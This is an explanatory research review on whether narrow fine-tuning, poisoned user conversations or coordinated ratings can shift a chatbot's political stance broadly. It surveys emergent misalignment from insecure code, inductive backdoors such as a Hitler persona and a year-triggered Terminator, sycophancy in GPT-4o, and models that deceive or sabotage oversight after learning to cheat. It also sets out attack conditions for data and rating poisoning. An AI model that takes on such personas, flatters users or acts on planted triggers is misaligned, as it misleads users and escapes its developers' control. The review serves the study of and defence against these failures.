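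The same correction applies to the most alarming results, which come from 85 leading questions about subjects such as race science and antisemitism. A judge rated how extreme the answers were, from 0 to 1. The original model scored 0.14, the right-trained model 0.40 and the model trained on balanced economics 0.29, so more than half of the right-trained model's increase would have happened without any right-wing slant. Fine-tuning on academic prose may have made the model more likely to discuss the questions' premises as if they were respectable hypotheses.

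The effect was much smaller on Gemma 3, an open model from Google with 12 billion parameters. By the judge's scores, training on right-leaning economics answers moved it 0.04 to the right, and training on left-leaning ones moved it 0.09 to the left. The balanced answers moved it 0.06 to the right, further than the right-leaning ones did. In the single-letter test, the right-leaning answers lowered the share of left-leaning choices from 39 to 21 per cent, while the balanced answers lowered it only to 32. But it is unclear whether the researchers swapped the order of the options for Gemma, as they did for GPT-4.1. The evidence on this model is fairly good for a broad leftward shift but mixed for a rightward one.

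The numbers were also smaller on an outside opinion survey, which consists of 1,506 multiple-choice questions that the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, had put to the American public. A model's score is the similarity of its answers to those of Democrats minus their similarity to those of Republicans. GPT-4.1 started at +0.05 and moved to +0.01 after training on right-leaning economics and to +0.07 after training on left-leaning economics. These changes can't be compared directly with the judge's 0.20 because the scales differ, but the right-leaning training removed most of the model's original lean towards Democrats.

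The survey's breakdown by subject shows that the effect spread unevenly. On gun policy in 2020, the left-trained model scored +0.21 and the right-trained model −0.03. On automation, trust in science and race in America, the two models differed by at most 0.01. A judge who reads open answers may detect a slant in framing that doesn't change which option a model picks in a survey.

Adding ordinary training data weakened the effect considerably. Graham and colleagues mixed the 200 economics answers with 200 answers to everyday and programming questions. The right-leaning version then produced a statistically significant shift in only two of the ten categories, the environment and science, and its average fell to −0.02. The left-leaning version still had a significant effect in all ten, but at about half the size. The researchers suggest that the right-leaning answers lost more of their effect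 because they ran against GPT-4.1's existing lean.

This is hard to reconcile with Chen and colleagues' result, in which political examples had a large effect at a share of only 2 per cent. The results could differ because Chen and colleagues used five times as many political examples, their examples were openly about politics, and their test prompt invited the model to take sides. Graham and colleagues' study is closer to the case of the two hundred conversations, both in the number of examples and in the way questions are asked. In a real training set, however, the conversations would make up far less than half of the data.

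The intervals that Graham and colleagues report cover variation between test questions but not between training runs, because they fine-tuned only one model on each dataset. Any single figure could therefore be partly luck. Luck is less likely to explain the overall pattern, since in all five pairs in the table above, the right-coded version moved GPT-4.1 to the right and the left-coded version moved it to the left. Graham and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own answers, or models that reason at length before they reply. Companies use both, so it is uncertain how well the results apply to current chatbots.

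### Sports teams and other tests

Fine-tuning can change a model's answers to many political questions without shifting them consistently to the left or right. Terry (2026), in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, trained one copy of Qwen2.5-32B to name favourite sports teams from the American South, and another to name teams from coastal states. Each copy was trained on just under a hundred examples, all with the question "What's your favorite sports team?" Terry predicted that the Southern model would become more conservative and the coastal model more liberal.

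Terry chose nine political questions in advance, and the models answered each with a number from 0 to 9. On eight of the nine, the original model gave one number a probability of at least 95 per cent. Both trained models spread their answers much more widely, and in similar ways. Both gave more support than the original to gun rights, a conservative position, and to abortion, a liberal one. They often rated their support for ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency, at 0, while the original rated it 5.

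The models' explanations did not always support these ratings. When Terry asked the Southern model to explain a rating of 1 out of 9 for gay marriage, it sometimes replied that it had meant 9. The coastal model once answered a question about a rating on abortion with a sentence about anxiety and taco ingredients.

Terry suggests two explanations. The original model usually denies having opinions, so training on blunt preferences may have taught it to express some. Or the training may have made the model less coherent and its ratings partly random. Training a third copy to name favourite colours would help test both ideas. If sport and region are irrelevant, that copy should change in much the same way.

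It is unclear why country music moved a model to the right when Southern football teams did not. The experiments used different models. The music answers covered a hundred different questions and often gave reasons, while Terry's examples repeated one question and gave only a team's name. Sport may also be less closely associated with politics than country music is. If Terry had not trained the second copy and had asked the coastal model only about ICE and abortion, its answers would have wrongly suggested a shift to the left.

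Other work supports a cross-topic effect but adds little independent evidence of its size. Zhang and colleagues looked for the internal units behind political slants and found the effect in four small models newer than Llama-2. However, they used Chen and colleagues' dataset and also asked the models for a politically slanted answer, so the same objections apply. When they froze the units they had linked to politics in general, the slant spread less to other topics but still spread.

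*Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* trained models on liberal or conservative conversations with several turns, which are closer to the data a chatbot company might collect. The training had less effect on test questions further from direct politics, but it still influenced results on a separate task that measured gender bias.

The same researchers also trained models on documents that presented claims about factory farming, the gig economy and unnecessary medical diagnoses as facts. The models changed their tone on directly related questions, but not on loosely related questions or other tasks. If this holds more widely, a group that wants to create a general slant would do better to get opinionated conversations into the training data than to plant articles on the web.

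### How this differs from what users can do

In the experiments on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.1, the researchers supplied the assistant's side of every example, whereas the fifty accounts mostly supply the user's side.

The researchers also controlled what else went into the training data, and in most runs they added nothing. They trained the model on the examples several times over and tested it immediately afterwards. A company would choose which conversations to keep, combine them with far more material and probably train the model further before releasing it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they did not design their experiments to reproduce how a malicious person would get examples into real training data.

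Some companies let customers fine-tune a model on their own data, and Graham and colleagues used OpenAI's service. Such a service gives an outsider almost as much control as a researcher has, but it changes only the customer's own copy of the model. A group could use it to run a slanted chatbot on its own website, but everyone else's ChatGPT would stay the same.

OpenAI's moderation check passed every dataset that Graham and colleagues submitted, because each answer was acceptable on its own. This finding does apply to users' conversations, because a company that screened them one at a time for hateful or dangerous content would have no reason to reject two hundred polite complaints about a public broadcaster.

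## Why would a model learn a broad stance when a narrow habit would fit the data?

A broad stance can be easier to learn than a narrow habit if the model already learned most of that stance in pre-training. People's opinions tend to go together, so a model trained on their writing learns to predict them as a set, and fine-tuning it on one opinion may strengthen the rest. Several experiments support this explanation, though mostly for harmful behaviour rather than politics. When the fine-tuning data also includes ordinary answers, the broad effect often disappears except in contexts that resemble the bad examples.

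The two hundred conversations about the public broadcaster fit a habit limited to that topic and a general rule equally well, because either would make the trained replies more likely. Fine-tuning usually changes the model's existing weights only a little, so the model is more likely to learn whichever of the two requires the smaller change.

### How correlated opinions could make the broad change smaller

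A writer who wants to close a public broadcaster is more likely than most to want lower taxes and to complain about state schools. A model that represents a writer's outlook can therefore predict the rest of an article better than one that treats each opinion separately. Pre-training on a vast amount of text could produce internal features that represent an outlook and influence the model's answers on many topics.

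A toy model shows why such features matter. Let the slant of the answers on topic $t$ be

$$s_t = a\,p + b_t$$

where $p$ is the strength of a general outlook, $b_t$ is a separate habit for that topic, and $a$ is how strongly the outlook affects each topic. Everything except $a$ starts at zero, and fine-tuning has to bring the slant on the broadcaster to 1. Using the habit alone, $b$ has to rise by 1. Using the outlook alone, with $a = 3$, $p$ has to rise by only a third. The smallest change overall, measured by $p^2 + b^2$, combines them:

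$$p = \frac{a}{a^2+1}, \qquad b = \frac{1}{a^2+1}$$

With $a = 3$, this gives $p = 0.3$ and $b = 0.1$. The slant on state schools, which the training never mentioned, is 0.9. Gradient descent, which adjusts each number in proportion to its effect on the error, reaches the same solution here. If $a$ is only 0.5, the slant on schools is 0.2, and the model has mostly learned a habit.

Adding neutral training answers on ten other topics cuts the slant on a topic that no example covers from 0.9 to 0.09. A strong outlook would slant those neutral answers too unless ten separate habits cancelled it out, so the smallest change that fits all the examples has $p = 0.03$. These figures only illustrate the mechanism, because a real model has billions of weights and nobody knows its value of $a$.

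### Insecure code and broad misbehaviour

The best-studied case of narrow training changing a model's broader behaviour involves computer code. Betley and colleagues (*Nature*, 2026) fine-tuned models on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for Python code and the assistant supplied code with security holes, without being asked to and without warning the user. The trained models went on to praise Nazis, lie about facts and give dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, *Conditional misalignment*, 2026). The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model for programming, according to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025).

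Betley and colleagues also trained models on two control datasets. In the first, the assistant answered the same requests with secure code. This did not cause broad misbehaviour, so fine-tuning on code was not itself the problem. The second kept the insecure code but changed the users' messages to request it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. These models also behaved normally in the original tests. This is strong evidence against simple copying, because the assistant's replies were the same as in the harmful version. The researchers' explanation is that code written at a teacher's request does not imply a malicious author.

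However, the educational version did not remove the effect entirely. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on it and then put ordinary test questions inside a request for class materials. On average, 7.1 per cent of the answers were misaligned, compared with almost none when they asked the questions normally. Models trained on secure code gave almost no misaligned answers either way. The rate for GPT-4o was only 0.3 per cent.

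In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) got results similar to those from insecure code by training models on bad advice in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. After training on bad advice about cars, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank to someone who needed money quickly.

They also trained o3-mini, a reasoning model, by reinforcement learning. A grader rewarded the model for its own wrong answers, so nobody had to write bad answers for it to imitate. It still became broadly misaligned on several subjects. In its written reasoning, it sometimes took on the role of a "bad boy" or of DAN, a character that users had invented to get round ChatGPT's rules. A single score per answer contains very little information about how to play such a role, so the model could probably already produce most of that behaviour.

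### Old bird names and a dictator's biography

Broad effects can also come from harmless examples. *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, whose abstract is reproduced in Schneier's *Corrupting LLMs Through Weird Generalizations* (2026), describes a model fine-tuned to use outdated names for birds. The model then behaved as if it were living in the nineteenth century, and cited the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention. It may have learned what kind of writer uses such names, which would explain the broader change. Many nineteenth-century authors used them, but hardly anyone uses them while writing about everything else in modern terms.

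In the same research, models trained on 90 harmless personal details that fit Hitler began to behave like him, although no single detail identified him. To answer as Hitler, a model had to combine the details with information about him from its earlier training. This is good evidence that a model can infer who is speaking from separate details.

The persona appeared mainly when a question asked for an unusual answer format. According to Dubiński and colleagues, the 90 questions all asked for this format, and the training data also contained 3,000 ordinary examples. The trained GPT-4.1 normally said that it was ChatGPT. When a question used the unusual format, the model gave its name as Hitler 31 per cent of the time and gave misaligned answers to 11 per cent of general questions.

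A backdoor can even depend on an inference the model makes. The researchers trained a model on the benevolent goals of the Terminator in the second film. When they told it the year was 1984, it adopted the malevolent goals of the Terminator in the first film. It apparently inferred the link between the year and those goals from its knowledge of the films.

Training on odd tastes can have a similar effect, even when they don't point to any particular person. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 to express unusual preferences, such as a love of out-of-tune recorder solos, and found some broad misalignment, which training on popular tastes did not cause. They suggest that the model somehow associates the strange answers with malice. Alternatively, learning to imitate any speaker so unlike the usual assistant may weaken the assistant's good behaviour.

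### Changing the model from the inside

If fine-tuning strengthens a persona that the model already has, researchers should be able to find that persona and turn it up or down. Wang and colleagues looked for it with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into simpler features, 2.1 million in this case. They picked out features that became more active after training on bad advice. Then they altered the activations directly, one feature at a time:

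$$h' = h + \alpha\, d$$

Here $h$ is the model's activations at a middle layer, $d$ is the feature's direction, and $\alpha$ sets how much of $d$ to add. A negative $\alpha$ subtracts $d$.

One of the most powerful features, which Wang and colleagues call the toxic persona, responds to quotations from morally dubious characters in ordinary text. Adding it to the original GPT-4o made the model misbehave without any bad training, and subtracting it from the badly trained models suppressed their misbehaviour. The feature therefore existed before fine-tuning and helped cause the broad effect.

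The toxic persona is only part of the explanation. Adding it produced more illegal suggestions but no more factual errors, whereas a feature related to sarcasm did produce errors. Different bad datasets also activated different mixtures of features, so emergent misalignment may involve several overlapping characters.

According to *geometric structure of emergent misalignment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Casademunt and colleagues cut the broad effect tenfold by removing directions associated with misalignment during training, without harming performance on the narrow task. A much narrower solution was therefore available, but ordinary training did not produce it.

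Runjin Chen and colleagues take a similar approach in their research on persona vectors, which are directions in a model's activations that correspond to character traits. Tan and colleagues list the Chen group's "preventative steering" among the methods that change activations during training to prevent a model from acquiring an unwanted trait. Nobody has yet established whether one such direction caused the political shifts that followed training on economics or music, but Graham and colleagues propose using persona vectors to find out.

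Soligo and colleagues (2026) showed that the broad persona is the easier solution for a model to learn. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues searched for narrower solutions by varying how the learning rate changed during training. They found none that fitted the narrow data equally well and was much less harmful elsewhere, though they say they may have missed some. They could also partly predict how harmful the fine-tuned model's answer to a question would be from the activations that the question produced before fine-tuning, so the original model has some influence on where the effect spreads.

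*Shared Parameter Subspaces and Cross-Task Linearity in Emergently Misaligned Behavior* reports that training on different narrow harmful tasks moved the weights in similar directions. Models with weights partway between those of two models trained on different tasks were also harmful.

The most direct internal evidence about politics comes from the four small models in which copying the activations of general political units shifted answers on every topic. Zhang and colleagues then froze those units during right-leaning fine-tuning to test whether the slant could spread without them. On Llama 3.1 8B, this lowered the average measure of spread across six training topics from 0.63 to 0.42, a fall of about a third. The paper gives the fall as 20.6 per cent, which matches the difference between the averages in percentage points. Freezing random units instead did not reduce the spread, which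 averaged 0.69.

Most of the spread remained. It fell by about half after training on crime but by only 8 per cent after training on science. Training may have produced the same outlook in other ways, or the method may have missed some of the general units. These units therefore account for only part of the political effect.

### An explanation without a persona

Minegishi and colleagues (2026) explain emergent misalignment by superposition. A model represents more features than it has dimensions, so the directions for different features have to overlap. As Graham and colleagues summarise the argument, fine-tuning that strengthens one feature also strengthens the features that interfere with it. If training moves the activations by an amount $\epsilon$ along the direction $d_i$, a feature with direction $d_j$ changes by

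$$\epsilon\,(d_i \cdot d_j)$$

where both directions have length 1. With an overlap of 0.3, strengthening the target by 10 units would strengthen its neighbour by 3, even though nothing in the training examples called for it.

The persona account predicts answers that make sense together as the views of one speaker, whereas overlap can also strengthen combinations that no speaker would choose. Graham and colleagues' right-trained models started to prefer starboard to port, which fits overlap or a simple word association better than a persona. A persona more easily explains the model that called itself Hitler, but 90 facts with the same neighbour might also activate that neighbour through overlap, so this case isn't decisive.

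The two explanations may be compatible. Graham and colleagues cite research in which correlations in the training data determined which features interfered with each other. If so, opinions might overlap inside the model because they often appear together in text, and what researchers call a persona could be a cluster of overlapping features.

### Giving the model another explanation

The educational version of the insecure code worked by giving an innocent reason for the bad replies. Inoculation prompting applies the same idea deliberately. In the training prompts, researchers tell the model to behave in the unwanted way, then leave that instruction out when they test it. In one experiment, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on answers to maths problems, with every answer written in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the model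 later answered other questions in English but still often used capitals.

The method also worked on insecure code. When the training prompts included "You are a malicious, evil assistant", the model still learned to write insecure code but almost never misbehaved more broadly. A similar-looking instruction that only mentioned users' requests for code did not prevent the broader misbehaviour, so the meaning of the instruction matters.

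Tan and colleagues think that the instruction makes the behaviour less surprising and so reduces the pressure on the model to change. In a simple choice between two replies, where the model gives the trained reply probability $P$ and a score $z$ determines that probability, the pressure on the score is

$$\frac{d \log P}{dz} = 1 - P$$

If the model would normally give an evil reply with a probability of 0.1, the pressure is 0.9. The pressure falls to 0.1 if the instruction raises that probability to 0.9. Because the prompt already supplies the evil persona, there is little pressure for training to build it into the weights.

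If this explanation is right, instructions that bring out a behaviour more strongly before training should also prevent it better. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in another paper titled *Inoculation Prompting*, found this in four of the five cases they tested, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. They could not make the comparison in the fifth because no instruction brought out the behaviour before training. One of their datasets contained persuasive but toxic Reddit replies, which shows that the method can work on text that ordinary users wrote.

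The exact wording of an instruction in the training prompts can matter a lot. In another experiment, Wichers and colleagues trained a small model on conversations in which the user had always solved a maths problem correctly. The model learned to agree with users even when they were wrong. Adding "Behave as if the above solution is correct" to the training prompts reduced this tendency, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made the instruction much less effective.

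What a model learns from a reply therefore depends partly on how well the preceding text explains that reply. If one of the fifty users asks for a speech against the broadcaster, the request explains the speech, and training on it may mostly teach the model to write speeches on request. If the chatbot attacks the broadcaster in answer to a neutral question, its own outlook is a more likely explanation. If a user argues until the chatbot gives in, the pressure explains much of the reply. This is a prediction, because none of the inoculation experiments used political conversations like these.

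Inoculation also leaves some of the behaviour in place. Dubiński and colleagues applied it to the 90 Hitler facts, using the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Nine of the ten trained models rarely or never called themselves Hitler without a system prompt. With the training instruction restored, they did so almost every time, compared with 31 per cent of the time without inoculation. They often did so even when instructed never to adopt unexpected characters.

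Models inoculated against insecure code had a similar weakness. One test prompt that closely resembled Grok's instructions from July 2025 caused especially high rates of misalignment in the inoculated models, but not in the original GPT-4.1.

### Training that stays narrow

Training a model on bad behaviour sometimes has only limited effects beyond that behaviour. When Wang and colleagues trained models to cheat on real programming tasks, the models showed more deception and sabotage of oversight, but no misalignment on the researchers' standard questions. Ordinary human-written data made models broadly misaligned only if the models had become slightly incoherent or had been slightly misaligned to begin with.

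Training on a mix of good and bad examples can tie bad behaviour to a particular context. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20 per cent of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. But when a user said they were bored on a fishing trip, 8.7 per cent of the answers were misaligned, compared with none for a user bored on a road trip. The model had learned something broader than poisoning fish dishes but much narrower than general misalignment.

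Mixing insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations produced a larger difference. The last column of the table shows results for the same test questions with a system prompt to format the answer as Python text.

| Model | Share of insecure code in training | Misaligned answers, ordinary prompt | Misaligned answers, coding prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | Under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | Under 0.4% | 25.0% |
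| GPT-4.1 | 20% | Under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | Under 2.1% | 43.3% |

The ordinary conversations largely prevented misalignment on ordinary questions, but not on questions that resembled the insecure training examples. The protection also depends on the kind of data. In Wang and colleagues' mixtures, misalignment appeared on ordinary questions when three quarters of the code was insecure, or when only a quarter of the health advice was wrong.

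Training on good examples can also undo much of the damage. Wang and colleagues started with a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned through training on insecure code. After they trained it on about 120 examples of secure code, its rate of misaligned answers fell to 0.1 per cent. In a similar experiment by Dubiński and colleagues, training on 10,000 harmless conversations brought the rate close to zero on ordinary prompts and to 0.41 per cent on coding prompts.

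If political slants behave like insecure code, a chatbot trained on the two hundred conversations and other material might answer neutral questions about schools normally and give hostile answers only when a user complains about state money. This backdoor could form without anyone planting it. A tester should therefore ask about schools both neutrally and in the style of the two hundred conversations.

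Memorised facts can stay narrow even without good examples to limit how far they generalise. In *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026) taught models new facts from biomedical and academic databases. For example, a model learned that a certain gene is expressed in embryos and that a certain drug targets that gene. The researchers then asked which drug targets genes expressed in embryos. Qwen 2.5 7B recalled 99.6 per cent of the biomedical facts but answered only 12.4 per cent of these chained questions correctly.

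The model often had the information it needed to give the missing answers. When Dai and colleagues copied its internal representation of the first item in the question from one layer to another, accuracy on the chained questions rose to 50.4 per cent. They picked the most effective layers after seeing the results, so this figure is an upper limit. They think the model had stored the facts in layers where its reasoning could not use them. Once it could recite a fact, its training error was almost zero, so training put little pressure on it to make the fact more useful.

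An isolated fact about a gene differs from an opinion about a broadcaster because pre-training is unlikely to have given the model a general outlook that the gene fact could strengthen, so in the toy model $a$ would be close to zero. A chained question also requires the model to combine two facts, whereas a political slant only has to influence one answer at a time. The failure to use memorised facts is therefore compatible with emergent misalignment, but it shows that a model can learn its training examples almost perfectly without learning anything broader. If the fifty accounts fed a chatbot invented figures about the broadcaster's budget, it might learn to recite them without becoming critical of state schools.

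## Does the effect survive when the examples come from users' conversations and ratings?

No published study appears to have tested whether coordinated political conversations or ratings can shift a chatbot's answers on unrelated topics. The closest experiments used abusive messages, invented facts and insecure code. Messages and ratings that an ordinary user could supply changed the trained models, but mainly on prompts that resembled the poisoned examples. OpenAI has also described two habits that spread widely through ChatGPT's replies after training with rewards. Users' ratings probably contributed to one, while the other came from a reward OpenAI had designed.

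Unlike a researcher who fine-tunes a model, the people behind the fifty accounts write only one side of each conversation and don't control the rest of the training data. Their two hundred conversations compete with those of everyone else who uses the chatbot, including people who like the broadcaster or ask about it out of curiosity. The company can also filter the conversations before training on them.

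### Abusive messages in a simulated chatbot

Weeks and colleagues recreated these conditions for dialogue-based learning, with other chatbots playing the honest users. They generated 24,000 ten-message conversations for each of two small models, one based on BART, an older language model, and the other a version of Facebook's BlenderBot. In a chosen share of the conversations, an automated attacker sent only abusive messages. The researchers trained the models on the users' side of the conversations, then counted toxic replies to 1,000 harmless and 1,000 toxic prompts.

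They tried three kinds of attacker. One picked abusive tweets at random, another was a chatbot trained to be abusive, and the third was a general language model prompted to be rude. The ranges in the table cover all three.

| Conversations poisoned | BART model, harmless prompts | BART model, toxic prompts | BlenderBot, harmless prompts | BlenderBot, toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0.6% | 0.04% | 0.6% |
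| 1% | 0.1% | 10–14% | 0.1–0.2% | 5% |
| 10% | 0.6–3% | 18–38% | 0.3–3% | 24–32% |
| 30% | 2–22% | 31–61% | 0.6–8% | 37–43% |

One per cent of 24,000 is 240 conversations, close to the number in the hypothetical case, although each training run used only half of the messages. This was enough to make the models noticeably more abusive towards abusive users, but hardly more abusive towards anyone else. At 30 per cent, the purpose-built abusive chatbot had a broader effect. The BART model gave toxic replies to 22 per cent of harmless prompts and 61 per cent of toxic ones, and BlenderBot to 8 and 40 per cent.

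At low levels of poisoning, the models seem to have learned to answer abuse with abuse, which is what the poisoned conversations mostly showed them. If they had learned to be abusive in general, they should have insulted polite users too. Each training example included the previous three messages, so every abusive message after the first appeared with an earlier one in its context. The honest conversations contained thousands of polite replies to polite messages. Similarly, the models trained on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary conversations misbehaved mainly on prompts that looked like coding.

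In a separate attack, Weeks and colleagues made the behaviour depend even more narrowly on the prompt by planting a backdoor that caused the BART model to give toxic replies to messages containing a particular word. With 10 per cent of conversations poisoned, the model gave such replies to 75 per cent of messages with the word and 1.3 per cent of those without it.

The classifier that counted toxic replies missed about a third of those in its test data, so the true rates were probably higher than reported. The toxic prompts came from Reddit threads in which someone had replied abusively, which makes them unusually provocative. Both models are tiny by current standards, with 140 million and 400 million parameters.

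The same pattern appeared in a somewhat newer model, Llama-2-Chat with 7 billion parameters. Cheruvu, Kanchi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimus*, fine-tuned it on ordinary conversations mixed with 30 per cent offensive ones. Its rate of toxic replies to toxic prompts rose from 9 to 51 per cent, but it gave almost no toxic replies to harmless prompts. In another mixture, 10 per cent of the examples were subtler ones in which the chatbot agreed with abusive statements, voiced prejudices about groups of people or ignored signs of distress. The rate of toxic replies to prompts like those in the subtler examples rose from 13 to 60 per cent, and again stayed near zero for harmless prompts.

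Prejudice is closer to ideology than swearing is, so this result counts somewhat against the hypothesis. The attacker even supplied complete exchanges, which users can't do. But a toxicity classifier would not flag a polite answer that is slightly hostile to state schools, and the broad shifts in the fine-tuning experiments on economics and music were mostly of this milder kind.

### What one user's ratings can teach

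A group that can only rate replies must first get the chatbot to write the desired text. Hillel and colleagues simulated a user who prompted a model so that it sometimes stated a false claim and sometimes a true one, then approved the false one. They built the rating logs themselves and mixed 200 poisoned ratings with 1,800 ordinary ones. They reported their main results for Zephyr-7B, an open model they trained with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) except where noted.

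| What the training rewarded | Multiple choice | Open answers |
|---|---|---|
| False claims about an invented animal, through ratings | Up from 5% to 51 or 65% | Mostly back to what the model knew before |
| The same claims, placed directly in the training data | 97% | 93% |
| False financial news, through ratings | Up from 34% to 81% | Mostly back to what the model knew before |
| Insecure code, through ratings | 53% | 60% |
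| False claims about the animal, through ratings, with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) | 11% | 5% |

The percentages are the share of poisoned answers. The top two rows show how much weaker the attack is when a user doesn't control the training data. A person with direct access to that data could make the model repeat the false claims almost every time. A user with only prompts and ratings could get the model to pick the false claims from a list about half to two thirds of the time, but when asked directly what the animal was, the model usually gave its original answer. The higher figure, 65 per cent, came from training prompts that also contained the question about the animal.

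More data made the poisoning only slightly more effective on open answers. In a preliminary test where 5,000 of 10,000 ratings were poisoned, the model repeated the false claims in 16 per cent of its open answers. No group of users is likely to supply half of a large company's ratings.

Insecure code was different, because the flaw appeared in 60 per cent of open answers with only 200 poisoned ratings. Hillel and colleagues suggest that strengthening something the model can already do is easier than overwriting what it knows. A political slant is more like insecure code, since any large model has been trained on many attacks on public broadcasters and doesn't have to learn a new fact to write another.

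The code experiment still does not show that the models learned a general rule. The researchers looked for the same security flaw they had rewarded, so the result shows at most a change in how the models write code. They checked that the models' general knowledge had not suffered, but did not test whether the models had also started praising Nazis or giving dangerous medical advice, as some models fine-tuned on insecure code did. Such a test would have been a fairly direct way to find out whether ratings can produce the broad effect.

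The simulated user's prompts may also have limited how far the false claims spread. The prompt gave the model a reason to make the claim, much as an inoculation prompt gives it a reason to misbehave, so training could reinforce the claim with less change to what the model says without such a prompt. But if this were the whole explanation, the multiple-choice answers should have changed less too.

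Larger models can also be led to write the poisoned text. GPT-5 did so in 43 per cent of trials, but Hillel and colleagues could not then train it on the ratings.

The result under DPO was much weaker, at 11 per cent compared with 51 or 65, although the paper calls it comparable to the main result. The paper does not make clear whether 11 per cent is the final rate or the increase over the original model. The effect may therefore depend heavily on the method a company uses to learn from ratings.

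### Does honest feedback dilute the poison?

Adding honest ratings did little to protect the model. After training on 100 poisoned ratings about financial news and 10,000 honest ratings, the model chose the false headline 73 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent before training. Hillel and colleagues conclude that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share, and cite a similar finding for poisoned training data in general.

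They suggest that ordinary feedback mostly has nothing to do with the false claim and so doesn't cancel it. A rough calculation shows how this could work. Suppose a company trains once on $N$ examples in batches of $B$, and $n$ of the examples are poisoned. There are $N/B$ batches, each with about $nB/N$ poisoned examples, and every example has a weight of $1/B$ in its batch. If each poisoned example pushes the weights by $g$ and the learning rate is $\eta$, the total push is

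$$\eta \cdot \frac{N}{B} \cdot \frac{nB}{N} \cdot \frac{1}{B} \cdot g = \frac{\eta\, n\, g}{B}$$

The dataset size, $N$, cancels out, so adding ten thousand ratings of recipes and holiday plans would lower the poisoners' share of the data without reducing their total influence.

Dilution can still weaken the effect in ways this calculation leaves out. Companies often use larger batches for larger datasets, which reduces the push from the group's examples. Later examples can undo what earlier ones taught. Most importantly, some honest users will discuss the broadcaster and approve balanced answers, which pushes the model in the opposite direction. A group would probably have more influence on a subject that nobody else asks about.

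The 73 per cent figure can't be applied directly to ChatGPT. It comes from two-option questions, on which the original model already chose the false headline a third of the time. In open-ended answers about the same kind of news, the model mostly went back to its earlier knowledge, even when up to 40 per cent of the ratings were poisoned. Also, 10,000 honest ratings are very few for a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users.

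### GPT-4o and the taste for flattery

Users' ratings probably helped make ChatGPT more sycophantic in April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that an update to GPT-4o, completed on 25 April, made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage their anger and impulsive decisions. The company began to withdraw the update three days later.

The update included a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, one of several signals that score the model's replies during reinforcement learning. The total reward for a reply $y$ to a prompt $x$ can be written as

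$$R(x, y) = \sum_k w_k\, r_k(x, y)$$

where $r_k$ is the score from one signal and $w_k$ is its weight. Suppose the main signal gives a flattering reply −1 and the ratings signal gives it +2. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the reply scores −0.4, so training discourages it. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, it scores +0.2 and training encourages it. OpenAI has not published its weights, but it believes that the changes in the update together weakened its main signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It thinks user feedback "likely" amplified the shift, because users sometimes prefer agreeable replies.

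A signal of this kind scores new replies that no user has rated. If it scores flattery highly, training can spread flattery to every subject. GPT-4o is therefore the best public evidence that ordinary users' ratings can affect a chatbot's behaviour broadly. The users did not have to coordinate, because enough of them liked agreement to shift the combined ratings.

The evidence is weaker for a coordinated political group. OpenAI changed several things at once, including how the model used memory and newer data, and has not published a test of the ratings signal alone. A huge number of people apparently preferred agreement, while the fifty accounts would contribute two hundred ratings. Sycophancy also has no fixed political direction, since a sycophantic chatbot would attack the broadcaster when talking to its opponents and defend it when talking to its fans.

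OpenAI's review before release also missed the problem. The automated test results looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. A few expert testers felt something was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. A mild political slant could get through in the same way if nobody tested for it. In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

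Other developers have found ratings hard to use directly. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes the repeated retraining of conversational models in public use, reports that models trained to predict a thumbs-up picked up several biases. People often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, just after the chatbot had thanked them or wished them a good night, so the predictions favoured flattery. The predictions also depended too much on the mood of earlier messages. After a failed experiment, the developers stopped using them as a direct reward and treated them as one of several scores for ranking candidate replies. This also gives a coordinated group less influence.

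### The goblins in ChatGPT

Starting with GPT-5.1, ChatGPT developed a habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins in its metaphors. Users were not the source, though the habit sounds like a joke that an online community might have taught the chatbot. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces it to the training for "Nerdy", a playful personality that users could select. The reward for this personality usually gave a reply a higher score if it mentioned a creature.

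ChatGPT had the Nerdy instructions for only 2.5 per cent of its replies, but those replies contained 66.7 per cent of its mentions of goblins. It therefore mentioned goblins about 78 times as often per reply with the instructions as without them. But in samples OpenAI compared over the course of training, mentions without the instructions rose by nearly the same proportion as mentions with them. OpenAI had applied the reward only when the instructions were present, yet the behaviour spread to replies without them.

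This shows that, in a production model, a habit can spread beyond the context in which the company rewarded it. The habit involved word choice, and nothing suggests that ChatGPT also acquired a wider outlook. Even after the habit spread, it remained far more common in its original context, as the abusive replies did in the experiments on poisoned conversations.

The habit also passed from one version to another. GPT-5.5 never offered the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did when Nerdy was not in use. OpenAI found many mentions of these creatures in the examples it had used to fine-tune GPT-5.5, and says that training on earlier models' replies can reinforce such a habit. If a group of users slightly biased one version of a chatbot, the same process could carry the bias into the next version without any new poisoned conversations.

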